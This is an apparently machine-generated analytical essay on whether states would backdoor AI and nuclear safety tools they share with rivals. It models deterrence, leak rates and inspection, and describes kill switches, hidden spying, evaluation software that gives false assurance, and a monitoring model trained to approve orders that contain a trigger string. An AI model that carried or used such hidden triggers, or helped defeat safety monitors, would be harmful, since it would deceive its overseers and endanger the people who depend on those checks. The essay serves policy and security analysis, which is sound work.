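# Whether fear of discovery deters a state from backdooring the safety tools it shares

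## What it means to backdoor a shared safety tool

States that compete in arms sometimes help one another keep those arms safe. During the Cold War the United States explained to the Soviet Union how it locked its nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, and American and Chinese officials now talk about how to test advanced AI before its release. Self-interest is enough to justify such help, because a warhead that goes off by accident, or an autonomous drone that fires on the wrong target during a crisis, could start a war that neither government chose. But a tool that prevents accidents needs access to the weapon it protects. A lock sits inside the weapon, and test software records where the weapon fails. If the state that built the tool has hidden a backdoor in it, the state that installs it gives a rival access to its own arsenal.

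The supplier is the state that shares a safety tool, and the recipient is the state it offers the tool to. A safety tool is a device, program, method or standard meant to prevent accidents, unauthorised use or unintended behaviour in the recipient's systems. A backdoor is a feature deliberately hidden in the tool that lets the supplier spy on, disable or deceive the recipient. One argument is that a sensible supplier would not add a backdoor, because the harm it would suffer if caught would outweigh anything it could gain. Whether this is right depends partly on what the backdoor is for and on exactly what the supplier shares.

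### The nuclear lock and its AI counterpart

The usual precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon by interrupting its arming sequence. The crew guarding the weapon does not have the code, which senior commanders release with the order to fire. A thief or an officer acting alone therefore cannot arm the weapon, and later American versions lock out anyone who enters several wrong codes. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They attribute this to the clear benefit to both sides of avoiding accidental escalation, and to the simplicity of the early locks, which American experts could explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Sharing PALs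 did not work with every nuclear state. A recipient might hesitate to accept a finished lock from abroad because it could also be made to reject the correct code.

The idea of an AI equivalent to PALs has been around for some years. Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of how states transfer nuclear safety technology, cites a remark to this effect by Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency, and a recommendation by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress in 2018. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also starts from PALs and suggests that the United States may again want, for its own sake, to keep a competitor safer.

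The comparison with PALs is loose. A PAL does one job at one point in one machine. A military AI system can go wrong because of its training data, because it meets conditions that nobody tested, or because its operators trust it too much, and no single device would prevent all of these failures. The safety tools a state might share are therefore varied: software that tests a model before release, monitors that watch it while it runs, procedures for reporting accidents, and ways of checking that a rival is keeping an agreement.

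Much of the published worry about sharing safety tools is about what a supplier might fear. RAND points out that an evaluation of a model's skill at cyberattacks could also help someone train that skill into a model, and that research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient models. Bucknall and colleagues describe four dangers of cooperation: it might advance AI capabilities everywhere, advance the rival's in particular, expose secrets, or give a motivated party an opportunity to do harm. Backdoors are an example of the fourth danger, and they are mainly a worry for the recipient.

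### Spying, kill switches and false assurance

A backdoor can serve three purposes, with quite different effects on the safety of the recipient's weapons.

A backdoor for spying sends information to the tool's supplier. Suppose the recipient borrows a program to test the model its drones use to recognise targets. The program runs the model on thousands of images and records every mistake. A hidden feature could copy this record into what looks like a routine request for a software update. If the test network had no outside connection, the feature would need another route, perhaps the error logs that engineers send to the supplier when they want help. The supplier might learn that the drones cannot pick out tanks under snow-covered netting, and could hide its own tanks that way. The recipient would still get accurate test results, so its drones would be no more prone to accidents than before,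 but they would be easier to beat.

A kill switch lets the supplier disable the recipient's system. For example, a monitor might watch a swarm of autonomous drones and order them to land when they behave erratically. Because the monitor already has the power to land the drones, the supplier would only need to add a hidden condition that also triggers a landing when the monitor receives a certain radio signal. In peacetime, such a monitor could work as advertised and prevent accidents for years.

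A backdoor can create false assurance by making a safety tool report a system as safe or compliant when it is not. For example, an evaluation program might omit the images on which an air-defence model fails to detect aircraft with a particular marking. The model passes, the recipient puts it into service, and the supplier knows about a blind spot that the recipient believes it has ruled out. If the hidden flaw instead makes the model misclassify airliners as bombers, the supplier has also helped cause the kind of accident that gave it a reason to share the tool.

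A backdoored tool can also give a false report about the supplier's own systems. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could slip "verification backdoors" into a jointly developed checking mechanism to feign compliance. Say two states agree to limit the computing power they use to train military models, and build a meter together. A state with a backdoor in the meter could exceed the limit while the meter went on showing an acceptable figure. The other state's weapons would work normally, but it would wrongly believe that its rival was complying. Bucknall and colleagues think the difficulty of doing this unnoticed would vary greatly from one mechanism to another.

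These purposes can overlap. A feature that gives the supplier general remote access to a computer would let the supplier read files, alter test results or shut down the machine.

### What does not count as a backdoor

An accidental bug can do all the damage a backdoor can. If a testing program skips the snow scenes because a programmer mistyped a folder name, the recipient still gets a false all-clear, and a supplier that notices the error first can still exploit it. A backdoor differs in being deliberate, but the code may not show that. A careful supplier would make its backdoor look like a mistake, so that even a recipient that found the flaw would struggle to prove intent.

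A power that the supplier openly keeps over the tool is not a backdoor either. Examples include a licence that expires or an off switch that both governments know about. The recipient can bargain over such a control, plan around it or turn the tool down. Even intelligence gathering can be done openly, on terms the observed country has accepted. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the aircraft may carry only agreed sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand or provide its own. A disclosed control would conceal a backdoor only if it also did something the supplier had not disclosed.

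Inspectors who enter a data centre to count its chips could also learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the building's security systems, as Bucknall and colleagues note. This may well be spying, and a recipient has every reason to object, but it differs from a backdoor because it doesn't require anything hidden in the tool the inspectors bring. It also calls for different defences, since escorts and covered equipment limit what a visitor sees but do nothing about a feature buried in software.

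### The forms in which a tool can travel

How easily a supplier can hide something depends on what it hands over. In the Soviet case, the supplier handed over a basic design. A basic design can be a bad one, but the recipient's own engineers have to build the lock, and the supplier never touches the lock that goes into the weapon.

A written standard is more detailed. It might tell the recipient which tests to run or which accidents to report. RAND mentions the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a comparable system from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Bucknall and colleagues see no way for a rival to do direct harm while helping to write such protocols, since the work does not involve access to anyone's AI systems. They add that states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. Their judgement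 about direct harm seems right for procedures but is less convincing for a standard that fixes the numbers inside an encryption method, because whoever chose the numbers may know something about them that the other users do not.

Some AI evaluation software is shared as source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program. Two examples are Inspect, from the UK AI Safety Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both run a model through a series of tests and score the results, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used both in a pilot exercise. A recipient can read the source code, change it and build the working program on its own machines, but might still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

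A finished device, such as a lock, a chip or a sealed box, gives recipients less information, so they must either trust it or take it apart. Proposed devices for AI include hardware that verifies how much computation a developer has used, and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant units that could protect a model against theft. Recipients of a program are in much the same position if they get only the machine instructions and not the source code.

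A backdoor can also be hidden in model weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, which people cannot read as they read program code. Some safety tools are themselves AI models. A monitoring model, for example, reads what goes into or comes out of another AI system and flags or blocks whatever looks dangerous. Companies already sell such products for commercial AI, and a military version might check the orders that a planning system sends to drones. Its supplier could train it to approve any order that contained a particular string of characters. The recipient would have all the weights and could copy and run the model as often as it liked, but would not find the rule written anywhere in the file.

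Joint testing offers another route to a backdoor, even without a lasting transfer. Bucknall and colleagues observe that testing partners may need privileged access to the evaluation systems and the models under test, and that someone could compromise either. They consider cooperation harder on shared infrastructure and evaluations than on protocols and research on verification. RAND, which is concerned with technology leaks and does not discuss backdoors, likewise recommends topics such as risk management protocols and incident reporting over technical cooperation. Both sources favour written procedures, which give a supplier few places to hide anything. But procedures also protect less by themselves, since somebody in the recipient's military still has to build the tests and monitors that carry them out.

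### What the United States and China have shared so far

As of December 2026, public contact between the US and Chinese governments on AI safety consists of talks, a planned warning channel and a stated intention to compare methods. They met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In September 2026, they held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington, they announced another dialogue for November and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

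Ahead of the US-China talks planned for November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

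When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for coordination on safety while Donald Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent gave one the next day, describing an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is a promise about conduct and includes no way to check compliance.

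None of these announcements mentions either government giving the other a program, a device or a model, though they would not mention a secret transfer. Some tools can also be shared without an agreement. The British institute has published Inspect's source code, so a laboratory in Beijing can download it without asking either government.

Unofficial contacts have produced more detail on military AI. In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on testing weapons and related systems that rely on AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the group's 22 recommended practices. It recommends that militaries test a system under conditions as close as possible to real use,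 and test it again when those conditions change significantly. Militaries should also identify the catastrophic errors the system could make, especially in strategic command and control, and work out how to prevent and detect them. Governments should publish parts of their testing methods and learn from one another's experience. Each military would do this with its own software and data. Because the experts shared practices but no tools, there was nothing for any of them to backdoor.

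## The argument that a backdoor would not pay

One reason a government might trust a program or device from a rival is that a backdoor would harm the supplier more than it helped. Spokespeople for companies under suspicion have made this argument most plainly. In April 2014 Scott Sykes, a spokesman for the Chinese network equipment maker Huawei, said that the company would lose 65 per cent of its business overnight if the Chinese government were proved to have spied through its equipment. He called that "corporate suicide", according to The Register's *Spy back doors?* (2014). Huawei did 65 per cent of its business outside China, so Sykes was assuming that every foreign customer would leave.

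Tony Scott, a former chief information officer of the US federal government, argued in January 2020 that a government was unlikely to put a backdoor in a widely used product, because the attempt would probably fail and somebody would probably discover it. He added that a single unambiguous backdoor would destroy Huawei's global business. SecurityWeek's *Huawei and Supply Chain Security* reported his views and noted that Huawei had paid for his white paper on the subject. A supplier with something to hide would make the same argument as an honest one, so it proves little that Huawei and its consultant made it, though the reasoning could still be sound.

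Sykes and Scott were talking about a company that sells telephone networks. No published work seems to make the full case for safety tools that one state gives another, so the four premises below are a reconstruction. They draw on deterrence theory. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2017) argued that a state may hold back from an attack even if the victim could neither block it nor retaliate. The two economies may be so entangled that the attack would also hurt the attacker, or the attacker may lose more in reputation than it gains.

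### The four premises

1. The recipient is likely enough to discover the backdoor.
2. Discovery would cost the supplier a great deal.
3. The expected cost, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the cost of discovery, exceeds what the supplier gains.
4. The people who decide whether to install the backdoor weigh that cost.

The case is in some ways stronger for a safety tool than for a telephone network. A rival's military expects hostility and employs people to take foreign equipment apart. It can keep a copy of the tool for decades, and the supplier cannot recover that evidence. Two states could also develop a tool in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws in it, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a way to expose backdoors in verification mechanisms.

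Discovery would also cast doubt on everything else the supplier had shared or sold, including to its allies. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published by the chip maker NVIDIA in 2025, similarly warned that building tracking features into chips would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Chinese regulators had summoned the company's executives over possible tracking features in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, while some US policymakers wanted to make such features compulsory.

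Discovery would also defeat the supplier's purpose in sharing a safety tool, which was to make the rival's weapons safe. If the recipient finds a backdoor in the monitor for its drones, it will remove the monitor, and perhaps some tools that have no backdoor, and fly the drones without them.

A backdoor may spoil the safety benefit even while it is hidden. One that makes the tool give false assurance does so directly. A kill switch adds another way for the system to fail, since a stray radio signal might accidentally land the drones during a crisis. But a backdoor used only for spying leaves the tool working, so the supplier can keep most of the safety benefit.

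Critics of Huawei have mostly disputed the claim that somebody would discover a backdoor. Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, responded to an official who had said that secret access to a customer's network "would be discovered immediately". Lin pointed out that the official had not called such access impossible, and that discovering it would take constant vigilance, which Lin thought nobody keeps up. Thomas Hatch, who used to work in US intelligence, told SecurityWeek that intelligence services favour backdoors that look like common mistakes. Scott's prediction of ruin was about an unambiguous backdoor, so it would not cover one that looks like a mistake.

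It is also uncertain how much discovery would harm a state. Nye observes that a state's reputation suffers only if others can attribute the act to it. He also expects a taboo against planting programs for espionage to be hard to build, because the same program can be harmless or malicious depending on its user's intent. A supplier caught spying might therefore lose less than one caught with a kill switch.

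### What a spying backdoor is worth

Suppose a spying backdoor gives the supplier intelligence worth v a year. The yearly chance of discovery is h, and the supplier loses C if the backdoor is discovered. The supplier discounts the future at a yearly rate r, so a gain of 1 next year is worth 1/(1 + r) today.

Let V be the value of a backdoor that is hidden at the start of the year. By the end of the year the supplier has gained v. With probability h the recipient has discovered the backdoor, in which case the supplier loses C and the gains stop. With probability 1 − h the backdoor is still hidden, and the supplier again holds something worth V. Therefore

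V = (v − hC + (1 − h)V) / (1 + r)

and solving for V gives

V = (v − hC) / (r + h).

The supplier must subtract the cost of building the backdoor from this. Apart from that cost, the supplier gains from the backdoor when v > hC, that is, when a year's intelligence is worth more than a year's expected loss. The discount rate changes the size of the net gain or loss but not its sign, because the benefit and the risk both recur every year.

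If v = 1 and C = 20, discovery would wipe out twenty years of gains, and the supplier breaks even at h = 1/20, or 5%. If the yearly chance of discovery is 2%, the expected loss is 0.4 a year, which leaves a surplus of 0.6. At a discount rate of 5%, the backdoor is worth 0.6/0.07, or about 8.6 years of intelligence. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 2 a year, and the value falls to −1/0.15, or about −6.7.

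Nobody knows v or C for a real tool, so these values are only illustrative, but they show why Sykes's argument is incomplete. Sykes describes how bad exposure would be but not how likely it is. If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, a supplier can expect to stay hidden for fifty years on average, and it may accept a very large loss at the end. The reply that backdoors are hard to find is also incomplete, because even a small chance of discovery will deter a supplier that has enough to lose.

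### A kill switch for use in a war

A kill switch brings no benefit in an ordinary year. In *Five Jeez*, Healey describes how one might work in Huawei's 5G equipment, which would run normally for years until a crisis. He reasons that China could use the switch only once, so it would save it for something existential, such as a looming war with the United States over Taiwan.

Let B be the value of the switch in a war, and w the chance that war breaks out in a given year. If we ignore the chance that war and discovery fall in the same year, the same steps as before give a value of (wB − hC)/(r + w + h). This is positive when wB > hC. With w = 1%, B = 100 and C = 20, the supplier breaks even at h = 5%, as in the spying example. With B = 300, it breaks even at h = 15%.

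A kill switch is probably less likely to be discovered than a spying backdoor. A spying backdoor has to send information out of the recipient's network repeatedly, and each transmission might reveal it. A kill switch does nothing noticeable while it waits for a signal. Healey remarks that the failure to find a backdoor in Huawei's equipment might only mean that there has been no occasion to use one yet. The supplier also loses C only if the recipient discovers the switch in peacetime, because there is little trust left to lose once the two are at war.

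Some backdoors, such as general remote access to a computer, would serve both purposes. Such a backdoor is worth installing when v + wB > hC. With the figures above, it is worth 2 a year and breaks even at a 10% chance of discovery, twice the break-even chance for either use alone.

### When the agency that gains does not pay

So far the supplier has been a single decision-maker that gets the whole gain and bears the whole loss. But an intelligence agency gets the credit for the intelligence, while exporters lose the sales and diplomats lose the agreement. If the agency bears only a share a of the loss, it expects to gain from the backdoor when v > ahC. With a = 0.1, a loss of 20 to the state is a loss of 2 to the agency, and the break-even chance of discovery rises from 5% to 50%.

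At a 10% yearly chance of discovery, the agency has a net gain of 0.8 a year, while the state as a whole has a net loss of 1. The same difference between who gains and who loses weakens Huawei's argument. Sykes gave a good reason why Huawei would not want a backdoor, but Western governments feared that Beijing would force one on the company. Chinese intelligence would then get the information, while Huawei would lose the customers.

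Parts of a government often judge the same risk differently. Nye gives the example of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and foreign ministry. He also describes how the Chinese military urged the government in 2009 to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government agreed with the bank. But the bank could object because it knew about the proposal. Officials who negotiate a safety agreement may never hear that another department has put a backdoor in the tool, and then nobody who would be harmed by its discovery has a say in the decision.

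### What the simple model leaves out

The yearly chance of discovery probably changes over time. A recipient might examine a new tool closely for a year and then move its engineers to other work. Suppose that the chance of discovery is 2% in every later year, and keep v = 1, C = 20 and a discount rate of 5%. A backdoor that survives the first year is then worth 8.6 to the supplier. The supplier would accept a first-year chance of discovery of up to about a third to get it, so one close inspection deters much less than its odds suggest if nobody looks again.

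The chance of discovery may also rise as engineers get better at finding hidden features. A supplier that sends out regular software updates could then quietly delete its backdoor, but it can't remove one from a lock already inside a warhead or from old copies of a program in the recipient's archive. The recipient might find the backdoor there long after the supplier had stopped benefiting from it.

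The chance of discovery also depends on how the supplier behaves. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) models a player with secret information whose opponent grows more suspicious with each action that reveals it, and ends the game once suspicion passes a threshold. When the gain at stake is small, the player may do better to fail on purpose. The opponent in the model follows a fixed rule, whereas a real recipient would also try to outguess the supplier, but the incentive is still plausible. A supplier that has learned that the rival's drones miss tanks under snow-covered netting reveals what it knows if it suddenly covers every tank. Suppose heavy use of the backdoor yields 2 a year at a 12% chance of discovery, and sparing use yields 1 at a 3% chance. With C = 20, heavy use loses 0.4 a year and sparing use gains 0.4. The threat of discovery would then lead the supplier to use the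 backdoor sparingly, but not to give it up.

Someone else might find the backdoor first. NVIDIA called backdoors and kill switches in chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and a backdoor in a weapon also endangers the supplier. A terrorist group might use it to take control of the recipient's drones and send them across the border. If such an attack has a yearly chance g and would do the supplier harm L, a spying backdoor is worthwhile only if v > hC + gL. With g = 1% and L = 50, the break-even chance of discovery falls from 5% to 2.5%. The supplier can reduce this risk by making the backdoor respond only to a secret code, but the code can leak.

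Retaliation is harder to put into the formula. Some of it, such as sanctions or the end of an arms agreement, adds to C. But a recipient that discovers a spying backdoor can also keep quiet and use it to feed the supplier false information. It might send test results showing that its drones cannot see through snow-covered netting when they can, so that the supplier hides its tanks under such netting. The supplier would go on counting v as a gain after it had become a loss. The damage from discovery also depends on when it happens. A recipient that finds a kill switch in a quiet year may break off talks, but during a crisis it might conclude that an attack is about to begin and strike first.

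### How much a hidden switch might be worth

The examples so far treat the gain as modest compared with what the state could lose. Some strategists would put the gain much higher, at least for a switch that could stop a rival's most advanced AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone's survival. They expect threatened states to sabotage the project before it gets that far and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

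Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that starts covertly and escalates. Insiders might tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers might degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, states could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps hide sabotage, and they expect some of these attacks to cause "minimal diplomatic fallout".

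A shared safety tool could give the saboteur access to a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a project's code and commands on site and confirm that it keeps to declared limits, without revealing its secrets. A supplier that had hidden a switch in such an inspector could use it to spoil the training run from inside. Suppose that stopping the project is worth 1,000, that the need arises with a yearly chance of 1%, and that C is still 20. The supplier then breaks even at a 50% yearly chance of discovery, and C would have to be 200 to bring that back to 5%. The supplier also might not worry about spoiling the tool's safety benefit, because if it believes that the rival's project might get out of control, it may see the switch as the tool's most important safety feature.

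But B should measure only what the switch adds to the supplier's other options. Hendrycks and colleagues stress how easy it already is to sabotage a data centre, and the easier it is, the less a hidden switch is worth. If the supplier already had a 70% chance of stopping the project by other means, and the switch raised that to 75%, the switch would be worth 50, not 1,000, and the break-even chance of discovery would drop to 2.5%. A hidden switch also does little for deterrence, because the standoff depends on each side knowing that the other is ready to attack, and the supplier cannot show its rival the switch without losing it.

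Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, thought costly sabotage unlikely while AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development. They expect states to attempt it once AI becomes central to making weapons and to the weapons themselves. As precedents, they cite Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems.

Banerjee and Aarne also imagine an attack in which discovery does the attacker no harm. In their scenario for 2028, Chinese operatives poison the training data of an American coding model. When the model's maker finds out nine months later, customers lose trust in the American product and Chinese software companies gain market share. By contrast, a state that backdoors a tool it has supplied is the first suspect. Fear of discovery may therefore lead a state to tamper with somebody else's product instead, which leaves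 the recipient at risk even if the shared tool is safe.

### One transfer or a continuing exchange

The supplier also has less to lose if it doesn't expect to deal with the recipient again. If it hands over one tool and plans nothing further, discovery would embarrass it and end that tool's safety benefit. If it values these losses at 5 in total, with v = 1 as before, it breaks even at a 20% yearly chance of discovery.

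In a continuing exchange, the two states might share test methods every year, warn each other of accidents and let their engineers meet. Suppose this is worth 1 a year to the supplier and that discovery would end it for good. At a discount rate of 5%, the lost cooperation is worth 1/0.05, or 20. This raises the loss from discovery from 5 to 25 and lowers the break-even chance from 20% to 4%. Nye cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players who expect to meet many more times can benefit from not cheating.

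RAND concludes from the PAL case that a history of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. A supplier caught with a backdoor in even a minor, early testing program could therefore lose agreements that neither side has thought of yet.

The calculation depends on the exchange being likely to last. If there is a 15% chance each year that it will collapse for unrelated reasons, such as a trade war or a change of government, the future cooperation is worth only 1/(0.05 + 0.15), or 5, and the break-even chance rises to 10%. The recipient must also be willing to stay out of the exchange after finding a backdoor. It has its own reasons to want safer weapons, and if the supplier expects it to return after three years, the lost cooperation is worth less than 3 and the break-even chance is about 13%.

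A continuing exchange also changes what the supplier could gain from a backdoor. Every software update is another chance to insert one, and visiting engineers learn where it would be most useful. But the recipient sees more of the supplier's work, so it has more chances to catch a backdoor. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Either way, the prospect of future cooperation restrains the supplier least when it expects a war or a decisive AI breakthrough soon, because it then expects little further cooperation and has the most use for a kill switch.

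## How likely a hidden backdoor is to be found

Break-even figures only help someone who can estimate the yearly chance of discovery, h. Nobody has measured h for a safety tool that one state gave another, but there is some evidence on each of the three ways a backdoor can be discovered. An insider may leak the secret, the recipient's engineers may find the hidden feature when they inspect the tool, or the supplier may expose it by using it.

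If these were independent of one another, with yearly chances l, i and u, the total would be

h = 1 − (1 − l)(1 − i)(1 − u).

If the chance of discovery is 1% through leaks, 3% through inspection and 1% through use, h is 4.9%, just under the 5% at which the spying backdoor in the earlier example broke even. Three small chances can therefore add up to a serious one. In practice they are linked, because inspectors can learn from a leak where to look.

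### Leaks by insiders

Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that intelligence agencies can no longer count on keeping a secret for 25 or 50 years. He gave three reasons in a preview for Just Security. First, computing makes leaks easier to publish and helps outsiders piece a secret together from fragments, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites. Second, agencies depend on technical staff, who often dislike secrecy. Nobody Swire met in the intelligence agencies used the word "whistle-blower" for Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed American mass surveillance in 2013. A leader at a large Silicon Valley company thought that over 90% of its employees would. Third, agencies that used to listen from outside a target's borders now break into its networks, where the target may notice them.

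The yearly chance of discovery, h, can be calculated from a half-life. If half of all secrets of some kind come out within 25 years, h is 1 − 0.5^(1/25), or 2.7%. If half come out within five years, h is 13%, and the spying backdoor would do the state more harm than good. Swire gives no such numbers, and his evidence is mostly a series of famous breaches, so it supports the claim that half-lives are getting shorter better than it supports any estimate of how much.

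Swire's reasons also apply unevenly to a safety tool. He thinks leaks have become more likely partly because agencies now spy through the phones and software that ordinary citizens use, which gives insiders a public-spirited reason to leak. A hidden feature in the test program for a rival's drones does not affect people at home, so fewer insiders would feel bound to expose it, though one might if they thought that tampering with a safety tool endangered everybody. On the other hand, Swire notes that Cold War spies leaked to the other side rather than to the public, and a single mole who told the recipient would be enough to reveal the backdoor.

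Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on leaks. His target was theories such as the faked moon landing, which would need a huge number of people to keep quiet. Suppose N people know a secret and each has a chance p of giving it away in a year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate, which makes the chance of exposure within t years

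L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that a leak is as likely in the twentieth year as in the first. Treating h as constant in the supplier's calculation requires the same assumption.

To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. The surveillance programme PRISM, which Snowden exposed, had run for about six years at an agency with 30,000 staff. That gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million insiders. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate. A scandal over bogus forensic evidence at the FBI, with at most 500 people involved, gives a rate sixty times higher.

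At the lowest leak rate per person, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% chance of exposure, or about 0.5% a year. The chance would reach 5% a year with nearly 13,000 insiders at the lowest rate, or about 215 at the highest. A backdoor needs far fewer insiders. If fifty people know about it, the chance of a leak is between 0.02% and 1.2% a year.

Whether the secret needs constant upkeep makes little difference. A backdoor might need none once it is in place, so the number of people who know about it would fall as they die. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), which fixed the formula for a changing number of insiders, allows about 1,328 people in that case for the same 5% chance of exposure over ten years.

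The fitted rate may be too high, because all three secrets it is based on came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can count the secrets that did not. If nine other programmes as large as PRISM had also run for six years and were still hidden, there would be one exposure in sixty programme-years instead of one in six, and the estimated rate would fall to a tenth of its value. Grimes admits that this could bias his estimate, but he expects the true rate to be higher than his figure because he deliberately counted whole agencies as insiders. Hagen also disputes that assumption, since people who had never heard of PRISM could not have leaked it. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 knew, each of them was thirty times more likely to talk than Grimes's figure implies. The two errors bias the rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

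Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's point that the people who exposed these scandals had not taken part in them. The FBI's whistle-blower reported misconduct by others in his laboratory, and the Tuskegee researchers had been publishing their results in medical journals all along. A supplier that plants a backdoor therefore has to worry about everyone who might come across it, including a programmer who joins the maker of the drone monitor two years later and wonders what some strange code is for.

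Even so, small groups can keep secrets. Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that no version of the argument from leaks rules out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit. The secret American and West German ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, lasted for about half a century. A leak also has to be believed. Hagen lists confessions to famous crimes that changed nothing because nobody could tell the true ones from the false. If someone warned the recipient anonymously about a monitor, it would have only an unconfirmed suspicion until its engineers found the backdoor themselves.

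### Designs and source code

Inspection is easiest when the supplier shares only a basic design, as the United States did with PALs, because the recipient can leave out any part it does not understand. The design itself could still be wrong on purpose. The CIA's Operation Merlin fed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, as Banerjee recalls in an essay on the sabotage of AI. But engineers who have to make every part themselves have good reason to ask what each one does.

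The chance of finding a backdoor in a mathematical standard is harder to judge, because everyone can read the standard and still miss a weakness. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, had been through two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), this took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

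One success does not show how many weaknesses the same model would have missed. But a military that could never have spared its best mathematicians for two years can afford to spend $100,000 checking each standard a rival offers it, and check again whenever a better model comes out.

A recipient that gets source code can compile it, or turn it into the machine instructions that a computer runs. If the recipient uses its own compiler and runs only the result, the supplier cannot add anything to the program the drones' testers use that isn't in the code the engineers read. Two teams can also compile the same code separately and compare the results. These steps don't protect against a backdoor in the source code itself, and a large program may contain more code than a team can read carefully.

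AI reduces the work of reading code, and it can sometimes replace that reading with a formal proof. Such a proof establishes that a program has a certain property on every input the proof covers, while a test establishes it only for the inputs somebody tried. These proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In a project with its partner Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, and a separate program can check each proof. In some cases Claude first repaired bugs it had found, as Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026).

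The mechanical check is important for rivals because the recipient needs to trust only the checker, not the AI that wrote the proof or the company or country that made the AI. The checker is usually a much smaller program, and the recipient can write its own.

However, a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. In one of Anthropic's examples, that property is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a large class of bugs that attackers exploit, but not an evaluation program that quietly skips the images of snow-covered tanks, because skipping an image is not a memory error. To rule that out, the recipient would have to state that the program tests every image in the folder and reports every result, and then have someone prove it. This is feasible for a simple program.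 It is much harder to state that no secret leaves through the error logs, because engineers want the logs to record what went wrong.

The RISC-V example also does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. A proof about source code guarantees nothing about the compiler, the chip, or the numbers inside a neural network that the program loads.

The supplier can also use AI to check a tool before handing it over, running the best available reviewers on it to see whether they notice anything. But the recipient can archive its copy and check it again five years later with newer AI reviewers, which the supplier could not have tested against.

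### Chips and sealed devices

The recipient of a finished lock or chip can measure the device's behavior from outside, or open it and compare its contents with the design. It cannot compile the device from source code, as it could with software. Opening a chip usually destroys it, so the recipient has to install a different chip from the one it inspected.

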